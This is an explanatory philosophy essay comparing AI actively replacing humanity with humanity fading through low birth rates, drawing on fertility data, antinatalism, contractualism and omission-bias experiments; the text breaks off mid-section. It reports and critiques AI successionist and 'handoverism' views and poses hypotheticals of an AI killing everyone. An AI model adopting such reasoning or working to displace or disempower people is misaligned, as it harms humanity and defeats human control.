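# Replacing humanity or letting it fade: omission bias and the distinction between doing and allowing

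## What is the difference between replacing humanity and letting it fade?

Human beings may one day give way to artificial intelligence (AI). Discussions of this are often about a sudden catastrophe, but it could also happen slowly and without violence. Both routes can lead to the same world, with no people and many AI systems running what remains of civilisation.

In active replacement, humanity ends, or something supplants it, because an agent sets out to make that happen. The agent might be an AI system, a state, or a small group of people who think machines would make better use of the planet. For example, the agent might kill everyone within a year or so, leaving AI systems with the land, the power stations and the factories.

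The other route is passive succession, in which humanity dwindles without being attacked, chiefly through low birth rates, while AI systems grow in number and no one prevents it. Women go on having one or two children each, as they already do in much of the world, so each generation is smaller than the last. AI systems take over the work that people no longer do. People die of ordinary causes, and after many centuries nobody is left.

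Many people may judge active replacement far worse than passive succession, even if the outcome is the same. One possible explanation is what psychologists call omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, or to prefer not acting for that reason. For example, a man selling a car he knows has worn brakes may be ashamed to tell the buyer they are good but feel hardly any shame at not mentioning them, though the buyer gets the same brakes either way. Calling this tendency a bias assumes that harmful acts and equally harmful omissions deserve the same judgement.

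Philosophers discuss much the same contrast as the distinction between doing and allowing harm, that is, between bringing a harm about and failing to prevent it. Someone who pours weedkiller over a neighbour's tomatoes does harm, while someone who has a full watering can but lets them wither in a dry week allows it. The distinction leaves open whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and a philosopher who thinks it is worse will not accept that the ordinary judgement to that effect is a bias.

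The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Similarly, when a language dies, one can be sorry for its last speakers, who have nobody to talk to, and separately be sorry that the language is gone. Active replacement and passive succession involve different ways of Going Extinct but end in the same state of Being Extinct. Anyone who judges them differently is therefore responding to how the end comes and who brings it about. The philosopher David Benatar uses the same basis to distinguish killing-extinction from dying-extinction.

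### How quickly low birth rates shrink a population

Passive succession would be a purely hypothetical concern if birth rates were high. *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the United Nations still listed as its flagship population report in September 2026, reports a global total fertility rate of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacement fertility, the average that keeps a population constant without migration, is about 2.1. It is slightly above two because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born.

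Some national figures are much lower. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a bank's note, gives the UN's 2026 estimates for the twenty largest economies, which range from 0.76 to 2.27 births per woman. Only one is above 2.1. Nearly a fifth of all countries and areas, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, have what the United Nations calls "ultra-low" fertility, fewer than 1.4 births per woman. Low fertility is not confined to rich countries. The 2025 rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Singapore's rate also fell to 0.87 that year, a record low for the city, and that South Korea's has risen for two years running but is still only about 0.8.

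The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The UN projected 2.23 births per woman for 2026, but the two economists, after correcting for recent birth registrations, estimate 2.19 at most. They put the worldwide replacement level at about 2.20, because mortality and sex ratios vary between countries. Qazinform notes that they concede the gap is within measurement error and think the direction matters more than the year of the crossing.

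The human population is still growing. Large generations born decades ago are having children now, and older people are living longer, so the total keeps rising for a time after fertility drops below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the UN's central projection is a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084.

Suppose that after the peak, fertility stayed at 1.4 children per woman, the upper edge of the UN's ultra-low band. The replacement level is 2.1, so each generation would be about two thirds the size of the last. After ten generations, or three centuries at thirty years per generation, (2/3)¹⁰ of the starting number would remain, which is about 1.7 per cent. Eight billion people would become about 140 million, roughly the present population of Russia. At 1.8 children per woman about a fifth of the starting number would remain,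 and at 0.8 only about half a million people.

Humanity would still not be extinct at half a million people. If the population shrank by the same fraction each generation, at 1.4 children per woman it would take about 56 generations, or nearly 1,700 years, to fall from eight billion to one. A real population would presumably die out earlier, once its members were too few and too scattered to find partners. If no one had a child from tomorrow on, humanity would end much sooner, when the last of today's babies died. That would take about 120 years, since that is roughly the longest anyone has lived.

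These sums assume that fertility, death rates and the thirty-year generation stay fixed for centuries, and that fertility is the same in every group of people. They also take the total fertility rate at face value. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* defines it as the number of births a woman would have if she lived through all her reproductive years under one period's birth rates. When many women put off having children, the rate falls below the number they eventually have.

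Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, examined whether low birth rates partly reflect the timing of births and will recover. They looked at cohort rates, the average number of children that women born in the same years have over their lives. Where cohort rates have fallen low, they have not rebounded. Policies that reward births can change annual rates considerably without changing lifetime totals much. They conclude that persistently low fertility is a likely future over a long horizon, though they call future birth rates uncertain.

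That is good evidence against expecting a quick recovery, but much weaker evidence that the rate will stay at 1.4 for three hundred years. The world average has more than halved since 1950, from about 5 to a little above 2, so there is little reason to assume the rate will stay constant.

Low average birth rates also might not lead to extinction, because groups that have more children make up a growing share of the population. Suppose that 99% of people belong to groups that average 1.4 children, that 1% belong to a group that averages three, and that children grow up to have families of the size they came from. The population falls for six generations, to about 17% of its original size, and then starts to grow. After ten generations it is back to 37%, and 95% of people descend from the group that began as 1%.

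This argument assumes that children from large families will have large families themselves, which is doubtful. Daughters of large families often have small ones. Birth rates have recently fallen most steeply among poorer and less educated women in low- and middle-income countries, and Aris points out that forecasters had relied on these groups to hold the average up. Of the 236 national trends that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted, 219 were negative and none was levelling off. So high-fertility groups make extinction by low birth rates unlikely only if some of them keep having large families for a very long time, though a few such groups would be enough.

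Conditions would also change as the population shrank. There is no settled explanation for falling fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern, and they offer an openly speculative one, that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. That might no longer hold on a planet with a tenth of today's population and machines doing most of the work. Governments would also have had several generations to respond. Passive succession requires that neither the new conditions nor any government response restores fertility for centuries, so "no one prevents it" is a larger assumption than it first seems.

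### Fewer people, or a smaller share of minds

Humanity's share of all minds can fall even while the human population grows. Suppose that AI systems count as minds, which is disputed, and that eight billion people live alongside one billion such systems. A century later there are ten billion people and 990 billion systems. The human population has grown by a quarter, and nobody has died early or had fewer children than before, but humanity's share of minds has fallen from 89 per cent to one per cent.

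The human population can also shrink without anything replacing it. According to the United Nations, the population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas by 2024, for reasons unrelated to AI. Replacement could happen much faster than this kind of decline, since copying software takes far less time than raising a child. A remedy for one may also do little for the other. In the example above, doubling the human population would raise its share only from one per cent to about two.

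Someone who is only concerned that there will be no more human beings need not mind a shrinking human share as long as human numbers hold. Someone who is concerned that people will no longer decide what happens on Earth could see that happen with ten billion people alive and well, through the slow loss of influence that some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Full passive succession combines the decline in numbers with the decline in share, and Being Extinct follows only if human numbers fall to zero.

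### Who wants AI to succeed humanity

Passive succession could happen with nobody in favour of it, though some people do favour succession. AI successionism is the view that AI may or should take humanity's place. The journalist Sigal Samuel described its adherents in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), after attending an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The symposium was on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that they would want it to replace them. The newsletter version of her story, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, mentions people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience, along with staff of think tanks that shape American AI policy. Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, however, since Brad Carson,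 a former member of Congress, also attended and spoke in favour of AI as a tool.

Dan Faggella, the market researcher who organised the event, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. In his view, consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and if AI could carry it further and have experiences better than any that people can imagine, people should consider letting it. The argument works only if AI systems are conscious and the amount or quality of experience in the universe matters more than who has it. In academic philosophy, Derek Shiller has made a similar proposal, that humanity engineer its own extinction for the sake of artificial creatures with better lives.

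Leading figures in the industry have used similar language with less commitment. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could be the "biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over) for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". The other possibility he described, which he preferred, was a merger of people with machines. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success "for a biological bootloader". According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers thought he was welcoming replacement, although the sentence does not strictly commit him to it.

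A milder, related view concerns control rather than survival. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people she has met in San Francisco regard ceding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that he did not prefer this but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop its arrival. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, relays the newest name for the idea, handoverism, meaning a transfer of control that happens "gently, and by choice". Much of this vocabulary (fading, handing over, stepping aside) suggests allowing more than doing, even when the speaker is helping to build the successor.

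Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a larger group of technologists who reject succession by separate machines but hope that people will turn themselves into digital "posthumans". Torres distinguishes a replacement view, on which the biological species should then disappear, from a coexistence view, on which it should carry on alongside its successors. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because posthumans would have no use for people who were taking up resources. This assumes that the powerful keep only what is useful to them, which is a guess about beings that don't yet exist. People who gradually become something else are neither killed off nor childless, so their case doesn't fit clearly into either active replacement or passive succession.

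Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the idea spreads because people who build a technology they believe to be dangerous feel an uncomfortable tension, and a story in which they are heroes on the right side of history relieves it. He may well be right about some of them, but the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, engages more with the arguments themselves. He used to believe them and still grants that nothing in science or engineering guarantees that humans will stay superior to machines, but he now disagrees with the conclusion. That premise is about what machines can do, and a duty to step aside would need a further premise about what is valuable.

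People judge actively replacing humanity more harshly than letting it fade. This may be omission bias, or it may reflect a defensible moral difference between doing and allowing harm. Psychologists can show that people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions, and perhaps explain why, without showing that people are wrong to do so. If the harsher judgement is a bias, the two judgements should be closer together, but that doesn't settle which one should change. A successionist could conclude that active replacement deserves less horror than it gets, while someone worried about birth rates could conclude that letting humanity fade deserves much more.

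## What else differs between killing humanity off and humanity dying out?

As people usually picture them, active replacement kills billions of people early and against their will, while in passive succession they die of old age. Someone who finds replacement far worse may be reacting to the early, unwanted deaths rather than to whether anyone acted. They might find an asteroid that killed as many people nearly as bad, though nobody causes it to hit. A harsher judgment of replacement is evidence of omission bias, or of a belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it, only if people still make it when the other differences are removed.

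### Early deaths and suffering

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. His reason for objecting to killing everyone is therefore not that he wants humanity to continue.

In what Benatar calls killing-extinction, something kills the members of a species until none is left. In dying-extinction, the members live out their lives and do not replace themselves. Real extinctions often mix the two. Hunters might shoot so many birds of one species that the few survivors never find mates and die of old age.

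Benatar accepts humanity dying out but not being killed off, for two reasons. First, killing cuts lives short, and although any death may be bad for the person who dies, dying sooner than necessary is worse. Second, killing someone without proper justification is wrong, whereas nobody does wrong when a person dies of natural causes at the end of a full life. Antinatalists, who think people should not have children, would face moral problems if they began a programme of "speciecide" that they do not face in urging people to remain childless.

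Both reasons assume that death harms the person who dies. Followers of Epicurus deny this, arguing that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. Benatar calls the assumption common sense, and most people will agree with him.

Many antinatalists feel the same way about killing animals. Efilism is a more radical view concerned with the suffering of all sentient life. According to *Better never to kill?*, it raises the question of whether the last humans should kill other sentient creatures to spare them suffering, an idea that is abhorrent under most forms of antinatalism, including Benatar's.

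If the eight billion people now alive have forty years left on average, killing them all within a year would deprive them of about 320 billion years of life in total. Passive succession would deprive them of none, because everyone would live as long as they would have anyway. A painless method of killing would avoid the terror and injuries, but people would lose just as many years.

Killing-extinction and dying-extinction can each result from an act or an omission. Benatar counts deaths "by the hand of nature" as killing, so if governments knew an asteroid was coming and could deflect it but did nothing, they would be allowing a killing-extinction. Someone could also cause a dying-extinction by releasing a virus that made everyone infertile. Knutsson (2022), who writes about which paths to extinction are morally permissible, mentions that others have raised this idea but sets it aside. Such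 a virus would shorten nobody's life, but most people would still be horrified by it.

### Consent and rights

One objection to the virus is that nobody agreed to it. People who choose to have one child or none are deciding about their own lives, and whoever releases the virus takes that decision away from them.

Low birth rates are not purely a matter of free choice, though. Some couples would like another child but cannot afford a bigger flat, and some people never find a partner. In passive succession, people also consent, at most, to small families. A woman who decides against a third child has not agreed to the end of humanity, just as someone who drives to work has not agreed to climate change.

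Actively replacing humanity would need far more consent than letting it die out, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could get that consent. A vote would not be enough, since 90% of people cannot consent to the killing of the other 10%, and babies cannot consent at all.

Killing people who have not agreed also violates their rights. Benatar gives the example that, on a view that takes rights seriously, it is wrong to take a healthy kidney from someone who refuses, even if the patient who needs it would lose more by going without than the donor would by giving it up. He uses the example in asking whether people may have children to make life easier for those already alive, and he thinks there may be a duty not to. He notes that some may feel it is worse to cause harm by creating people than to allow harm by not creating them, but he finds it more plausible that the wrong lies in using the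 new people as mere means. On this way of thinking, having a child is the harmful act and staying childless is the omission, whereas someone worried about birth rates would see the harm in staying childless.

Most people think of the right to life mainly as a right not to be killed. A right to be rescued, if there is one, is much weaker. So someone who says that replacing humanity is worse than letting it die out because replacement violates rights may already be relying partly on the distinction between doing and allowing, and would then have to defend that distinction.

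### Does anyone lose out if nobody is harmed?

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has argued that extinction would not be wrong if it imposed no involuntary harm on people who already exist. She works within contractualism, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To reject a principle, someone has to point to what it would do to a person. Saying that the world as a whole would be worse is not enough.

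Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, bring existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She rejects the first because someone who never exists cannot lose anything or object. She also rejects the end of civilisation as a reason in itself, though the distress of living people who knew it was coming would count as trauma. The remaining reasons are pain, death and trauma, which affect people who can object.

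Having a reason to object to a principle is not always enough to reject it. An attacker has a reason to object to a principle that permits killing in self-defence, but the reasons in favour of the principle may be stronger. Finneron-Burns discusses whether the reasons for wiping out humanity could ever be strong enough. Her example is Crake, a character in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* who sets out to do it for the sake of the environment. Perhaps the environment matters so much to Crake that he cannot live a fulfilling life without saving it. She answers that other people's reasons not to be killed must surely outweigh his. The same answer would apply to a successionist who felt that his life was wasted unless AI took over.

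By this standard, active replacement in its usual form is a terrible wrong, while a decline in which everyone lives out the life they chose is not wrong. Finneron-Burns reaches this result without relying on the distinction between doing and allowing. She discusses causing and allowing extinction interchangeably and doesn't find the difference important in this context.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the step about unborn people. They say that Finneron-Burns, and Johann Frick, who has argued along similar lines, assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek think the moral theories themselves do not require this assumption. They draw on Derek Parfit, who thought that coming into existence can be good for a person even though never existing would not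 have been worse for them. If he was right, a possible person might have a claim to exist, and a contractualist would have to weigh it against the claims of people who already exist.

Finneron-Burns has an answer to this kind of reply. Every combination of a sperm and an egg is a possible person, and a woman can carry only one pregnancy at a time. If all these possible people could reasonably object to not existing, everyone would be acting wrongly all the time, even people trying to have as many children as they could. This is a good objection to the idea that such claims are strong, but it is less effective against the idea that they are weak, since the burdens of pregnancy and child-rearing could then usually outweigh them. Trillions of weak claims might add up to a great deal, but contractualists generally refuse to combine different people's claims. So even if Beard and Kaczmarek are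 right, it is unclear how wrong extinction would be on a contractualist view.

Their reply also does little to distinguish the two scenarios. A possible person loses just as much whether their potential parents died or chose not to have children. If possible people have claims, passive succession is worse than Finneron-Burns thinks and looks more like active replacement.

### A slow end and a quick one

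More people would get to live if humanity ended slowly. If fertility stayed at 1.4 children per woman, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and all later generations together would be twice the size of the present one (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ... = 2). At about 130 million births a year, a thirty-year generation is roughly four billion people, so about eight billion more would live before the end. Anyone who thinks their lives would be worth having has a reason to prefer passive succession, and that reason doesn't depend on who acts.

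Benatar treats the same eight billion lives as a reason against a slow decline. He argues that the last people will suffer whenever humanity ends, so delaying the end gains nothing, and each generation in between is harmed by existing.

People can also stop a slow decline. Estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last range from about 150 people to about 40,000. Starting from eight billion, a population with 1.4 children per woman would take about thirty generations, or 900 years, to shrink to 40,000, and people could start having larger families at any time before then. Killing everyone within a year would leave no such opportunity. People might lose the opportunity much sooner, though, if AI systems came to control the farms and hospitals and did not support a larger human population.

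Dying out may be worse for the last generation than a quick end. Their hopes for a future beyond their own lives would be disappointed more completely than those of any earlier generation, and there would be no younger people to grow food, keep order, run the hospitals and bury the dead. Benatar describes both burdens but is not at all sure that these people would suffer more than many people in every generation already do.

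He also considers "phased extinction", in which people have a limited number of children so that fewer are left to face the end. He compares stopping all births at once with having children at about three quarters of the replacement rate, or roughly 1.6 per woman. The gradual decline would make life easier for people already alive, who would have younger workers to support them in old age. But it would also bring more people into existence, and since he thinks existence harms each of them, he doubts that it would clearly reduce the total harm.

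Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticizes Benatar for writing about human beings in the vaguest and most abstract way, which seems fair here. In a real decline, some countries would run out of young workers generations before others, and rich old people would presumably buy care that poor ones went without. In passive succession, AI systems might fill some of these gaps, but the last generation would still have no human descendants. It is hard to guess how much this would trouble people who had always known it was coming.

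### Intending and foreseeing

Active replacement is deliberate, whereas people may see passive succession coming without wanting it. Philosophers distinguish intending a result, either as a goal or as a means to one, from merely foreseeing it. This distinction matters most in the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good.

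The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* uses two bombers to illustrate the difference between intending deaths and only foreseeing them. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. According to the doctrine, terror bombing is wrong, but tactical bombing may be permissible if the target is important enough and the pilot keeps civilian deaths as low as possible. Not wanting the deaths is not enough to justify them. By the same reasoning, a government that foresaw humanity's end would need a good reason to do nothing.

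Both bombers kill, so the difference between them is not one between doing and allowing. That distinction often coincides with the one between intending and foreseeing, because people who intend a death usually act to bring it about, while most of the deaths people allow are ones they would rather did not happen. Someone who never gives to famine relief, for example, does not want anyone to starve. Examples often compare an intended harm that someone causes with a foreseen harm that someone allows, and the encyclopedia lists the resulting confusion of the two distinctions among the common misinterpretations of double effect.

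In humanity's case too, the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't always match the one between intending and foreseeing. Ministers who hoped that AI would inherit the Earth might leave low birth rates alone for that reason. They would intend humanity's extinction but only allow it. A company might cover farmland with data centres, knowing that higher food prices would lead people to have fewer children but wishing that they wouldn't. It would have helped to cause a decline that it foresaw but didn't intend.

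Many people who let humanity fade would probably not have extinction in mind, or would give it little weight. Knutsson defends people who think that extinction would be less bad than humanity's continued existence, or that other things matter more than preventing extinction. Such a person might argue for spending less on colonising space and more on preventing violence now. Knutsson thinks this is plausibly permissible, partly because the person need not aim at extinction and may just give it less weight in the decision.

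Some philosophers, including Scanlon, deny that an agent's intention affects whether an act is permissible. They think the intention bears on how well the agent reasoned. A successionist who plans to replace humanity might then deserve more blame than an indifferent official, even if carrying out the plan were no worse than letting humanity die out.

It is also risky to use intention to explain people's verdicts, because the verdict can affect whether they see an intention. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. People may see the death as a side effect if he does it to save five other workers, but be readier to say he intended it if he does it to save a rare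 wildflower, even though the death does nothing to help him achieve his goal in either case. Similarly, people who already think it monstrous for AI to replace humanity may be quicker to see a plan behind it.

### Removing the differences

A fair comparison would remove the differences a few at a time. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it, so the replacement and the decline become more alike.

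| Replacement | Decline | Differences removed | Differences that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system violently kills everyone within a year. | Families stay small for centuries, and the last old people have nobody to look after them. | None | All of them |
| The AI system kills everyone painlessly in their sleep. | Families stay small, and machines keep the last old people comfortable. | Suffering, including the last generation's | Early death, speed, chance to reverse, consent, rights, intention, action |
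| An agent releases a virus that makes everyone infertile, and people live out their lives. | Everyone happens to have no children from now on, and people live out their lives. | Early death, speed | Chance to reverse, consent, rights, intention, action |
| An agent secretly doses the water so that women average 1.4 children. Any later generation could find out and stop it. | Women average 1.4 children for ordinary reasons. Any later generation could have more. | Chance to reverse | Consent, rights, intention, action |
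| Everyone agrees, fully informed, to a plan to average 1.4 children while AI systems gradually take over. Each generation is free to withdraw. | Women average 1.4 children by choice while AI systems gradually take over. Nobody planned it. | Consent, rights | Intention, action |

In the last row, nobody suffers, dies early or loses a right, and the two declines take equally long. Someone who still judges the planned replacement worse cannot appeal to consent, because if anything there is more of it in the planned version. Everyone there agreed to the end of humanity, whereas in the unplanned version they agreed only to small families. Similarly, few people would think it worse for a chess club to close because its members voted to close it than because fewer of them turned up each winter.

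The last pair still leaves unexplained why it should matter that people mean to end humanity and take steps to do it. The aim and the act are two differences, and separating them would take two more cases. Suppose that everyone wants AI to succeed humanity, notices that the birth rate has already fallen to 1.4, and leaves it alone for that reason. They want humanity to end but do nothing to cause it. Or suppose that everyone takes a medicine that prevents dementia, knowing and regretting that it lowers the birth rate to 1.4. They cause the decline without aiming to end humanity.

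If taking the medicine seems as innocent as the unplanned decline, people were probably objecting to the aim. If leaving the birth rate alone seems innocent even with that aim, they were probably objecting to the act, and the question of whether their objection reflects omission bias or a defensible distinction between doing and allowing arises only then. On Finneron-Burns's view, all of these cases are morally the same because nobody is harmed against their will, so a contractualist who is still repelled by the plan has to explain that reaction or give it up.

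People might also judge the replacement more harshly because they don't believe the description of it. No real plan to replace humanity would have the informed agreement of every living person, and anyone told that one did would be right to suspect fraud or pressure. A harsher judgment based on that suspicion would be neither omission bias nor a view about doing and allowing. The unplanned decline arouses less suspicion because birth rates in many countries are already too low to sustain their populations, and nobody planned that.

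## What have experiments on omission bias found?

For more than thirty years, psychologists have compared harmful acts with harmful omissions that are otherwise alike, using harms such as stomach aches and traffic fines rather than the end of humanity. In a typical experiment, two people want the same harm and bring it about, one by doing something and the other by keeping quiet, and participants say whether one of them behaved worse. Many say that the one who acted did, but many others see no difference.

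### The tennis player and the witness

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania a story about John, the best player at a local tennis club. He is about to play Ivan Lendl, a famous professional, in the final of a tournament. The winner will get $10,000 more than the loser. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing and Lendl orders it. In another, Lendl chooses it himself, and John could have warned him but says nothing. In both endings, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

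The students rated John's morality in each ending from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in that situation). The researchers showed them all the endings side by side, paid them by the hour and asked for written reasons, so these were considered judgements. Thirty-seven of the 57 rated John's silence less bad than his recommendation, and one rated it worse. Those who rated the two differently put them about 28 points apart on average.

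In a second story, Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, who comes from her town. She either tells the police that the other driver caused the accident or tells them nothing. Thirty-nine of the students thought lying was worse, and none thought staying silent was worse.

The students might have thought that John was more determined to make Lendl ill when he recommended the dressing than when he kept quiet. Spranca and colleagues therefore changed the story for another 36 students, so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Thirty-three students agreed that John's intention was the same whether he recommended the dressing or kept quiet. Ten of those 33 still found the recommendation more immoral, and none found the silence more immoral. The share who judged the recommendation more harshly was much smaller than before, but the researchers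 had also left out the story's ending and asked the question differently, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from making the intentions equal.

Some people will even accept a worse outcome to avoid acting. In a version of the runaway train problem, three men are working on one track and two on another, and a mechanic can leave the train on its track or switch it to the other. Of 32 students who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to leave it heading for them. Two students preferred leaving the three men in danger to switching the train towards the two.

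A medical example gave a similar result. An infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment prevents this but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Most of the 48 students rated the treatment far above doing nothing, but 13% of the comparisons favoured doing nothing. When the researchers swapped the two risks, so that treatment was the more dangerous option, only 2% of the comparisons favoured treatment. This bias towards doing nothing appeared whether the students imagined themselves as the doctor, the patient or a public health official.

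Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested more serious wrongs. According to *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011), participants judged it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote from someone who has been poisoned, even when intentions and outcomes were carefully matched. Cushman and colleagues called this the action principle. They also tested two other principles, that people judge harm more harshly when it is the aim of an action than when it is a by-product, and when it involves physical contact with the victim.

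### The vaccine that sometimes kills

Participants in the tennis and accident stories judge somebody else, but Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to make a choice themselves. They described a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. Fifty-three students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought the government should still make vaccination compulsory.

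Someone who only wanted to minimize children's deaths would accept a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high. Another 23% would not accept any deaths from the vaccine, so they would let ten children die of the disease rather than have the vaccine kill one. Most of the rest chose a number in between. Making the vaccine five times as expensive hardly changed the answers.

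Some students may simply have disliked compulsion. In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron asked 28 students about a law requiring vaccination and about vaccinating their own child. On average, the students would support the law if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.8 children in 10,000, and would vaccinate their own child if it killed no more than about 5.5. Nobody was forcing them to vaccinate their own child, so dislike of compulsion cannot explain much of the reluctance.

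Students' choices depended more on whether the vaccine killed children who would otherwise have lived. In one version of the first experiment, the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The number of lives saved was the same as before, but the share of students who accepted the highest vaccine death rate rose from 9% to 47%. In the original version, some students had commented that a vaccination programme would be wrong because it would cause some children's deaths, even if it saved more.

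Students were also less willing to vaccinate if they knew that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but that there was no way to tell which ones, even though the overall risk was the same. Hearing that some unidentifiable children were especially vulnerable to the disease had no clear effect. So missing information deterred them when it concerned the effects of acting, but not when it concerned the effects of not acting.

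Ritov and Baron told another 40 students that the vaccine would kill 10 children in 100,000 and asked how many the disease would have to kill before they would vaccinate. The average answer was 2,584, but some answers were extreme, and a few enormous numbers can pull up an average, so it is a poor guide to the typical student's answer. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether such studies show omission bias. One complaint about the studies is that asking people to balance unfamiliar probabilities is a strange way to find out whether they would vaccinate a child.

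### How large the effect is

Three decades later, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and accident experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. They published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Unlike in the original experiment, each participant saw only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare an act with an omission and decide whether the two should be judged differently.

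The difference remained. The table gives it in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A positive number means participants gave a higher rating when the person acted.

| What participants rated | Tennis story | Accident story |
|---|---|---|
| How immoral the behaviour was | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| How much compensation the victim should get | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Whether the person intended the harm | 0.28 | 0.58 |
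| Whether the person understood the effect on the victim | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Whether the person regrets it | −0.18 | −0.26 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.45 means that when one person judges the act and another judges the omission, the one judging the act will be harsher about five times in eight, compared with four in eight if there were no omission bias. The tendency is real but far from universal, and a few friends talking together could easily miss it.

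The result for regret surprised Jamison and colleagues, because earlier research had found that people expect more regret after a bad outcome caused by acting than by not acting. Their participants thought that John and Ellen regretted their behaviour slightly more when they had stayed silent than when they had acted. The researchers suggest that participants may have imagined John and Ellen regretting that they had not done more to get what they wanted. They also suggest that people may be reluctant to credit someone with remorse if they think that person has done something very wrong.

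All participants read the tennis story before the accident story, so the first may have influenced their responses to the second. The tennis result does not have this problem, and it is about the same size as the accident result.

The most systematic estimate of omission bias comes from Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022). *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* combined 49 results from 21 samples of participants, reported in 13 articles, using methods registered in advance. The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.45, a measure nearly the same as Cohen's *d*. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be barely noticeable or fairly large.

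They found larger differences in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions. Their tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results over dull ones, were mixed, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. The studies were too few to settle what makes the effect stronger or weaker. After adjusting for the small number of studies, they found some sign that it depends on the person's role, whether people are thinking about themselves or others, the kind of outcome and the study's design.

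The larger figure for moral judgements is more relevant to comparing active replacement with passive succession, because hardly anyone will ever have to choose between the two. But these figures are averages across scenarios involving minor cheating, investments and medical risks, so we cannot use them to estimate how much worse people would find it for an AI system to end humanity than for humanity to fade.

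### Do people think omissions cause less?

The students in the tennis experiment often said that John did less to cause Lendl's stomach ache when he only kept quiet. Among those who gave clear answers about causes, 22 of the 26 who judged silence less harshly said that John's causal role was smaller and that this was a good reason for their verdict. Nine of the 15 who judged silence just as harshly said that he caused the illness just as much by saying nothing.

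These answers fit the idea that people blame omissions less because they see them as weaker causes, but participants may also have reached a verdict first and then looked for a reason. There is separate evidence that moral judgements affect judgements about causes. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described two people who each take one of the last two pens from a cup. Only one of them breaks a rule by taking a pen, and participants were more inclined to say that this person had caused the shortage.

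Spranca and colleagues tested what makes an omission seem like a weaker cause by changing one feature at a time. In one story, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. Either the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it, or he happens to be blocking the signal by standing next to the antenna and does not move. He does nothing in both versions, but in the first the message would not have arrived even if he had been elsewhere. Fourteen of 27 students thought it was worse to stand in the way.

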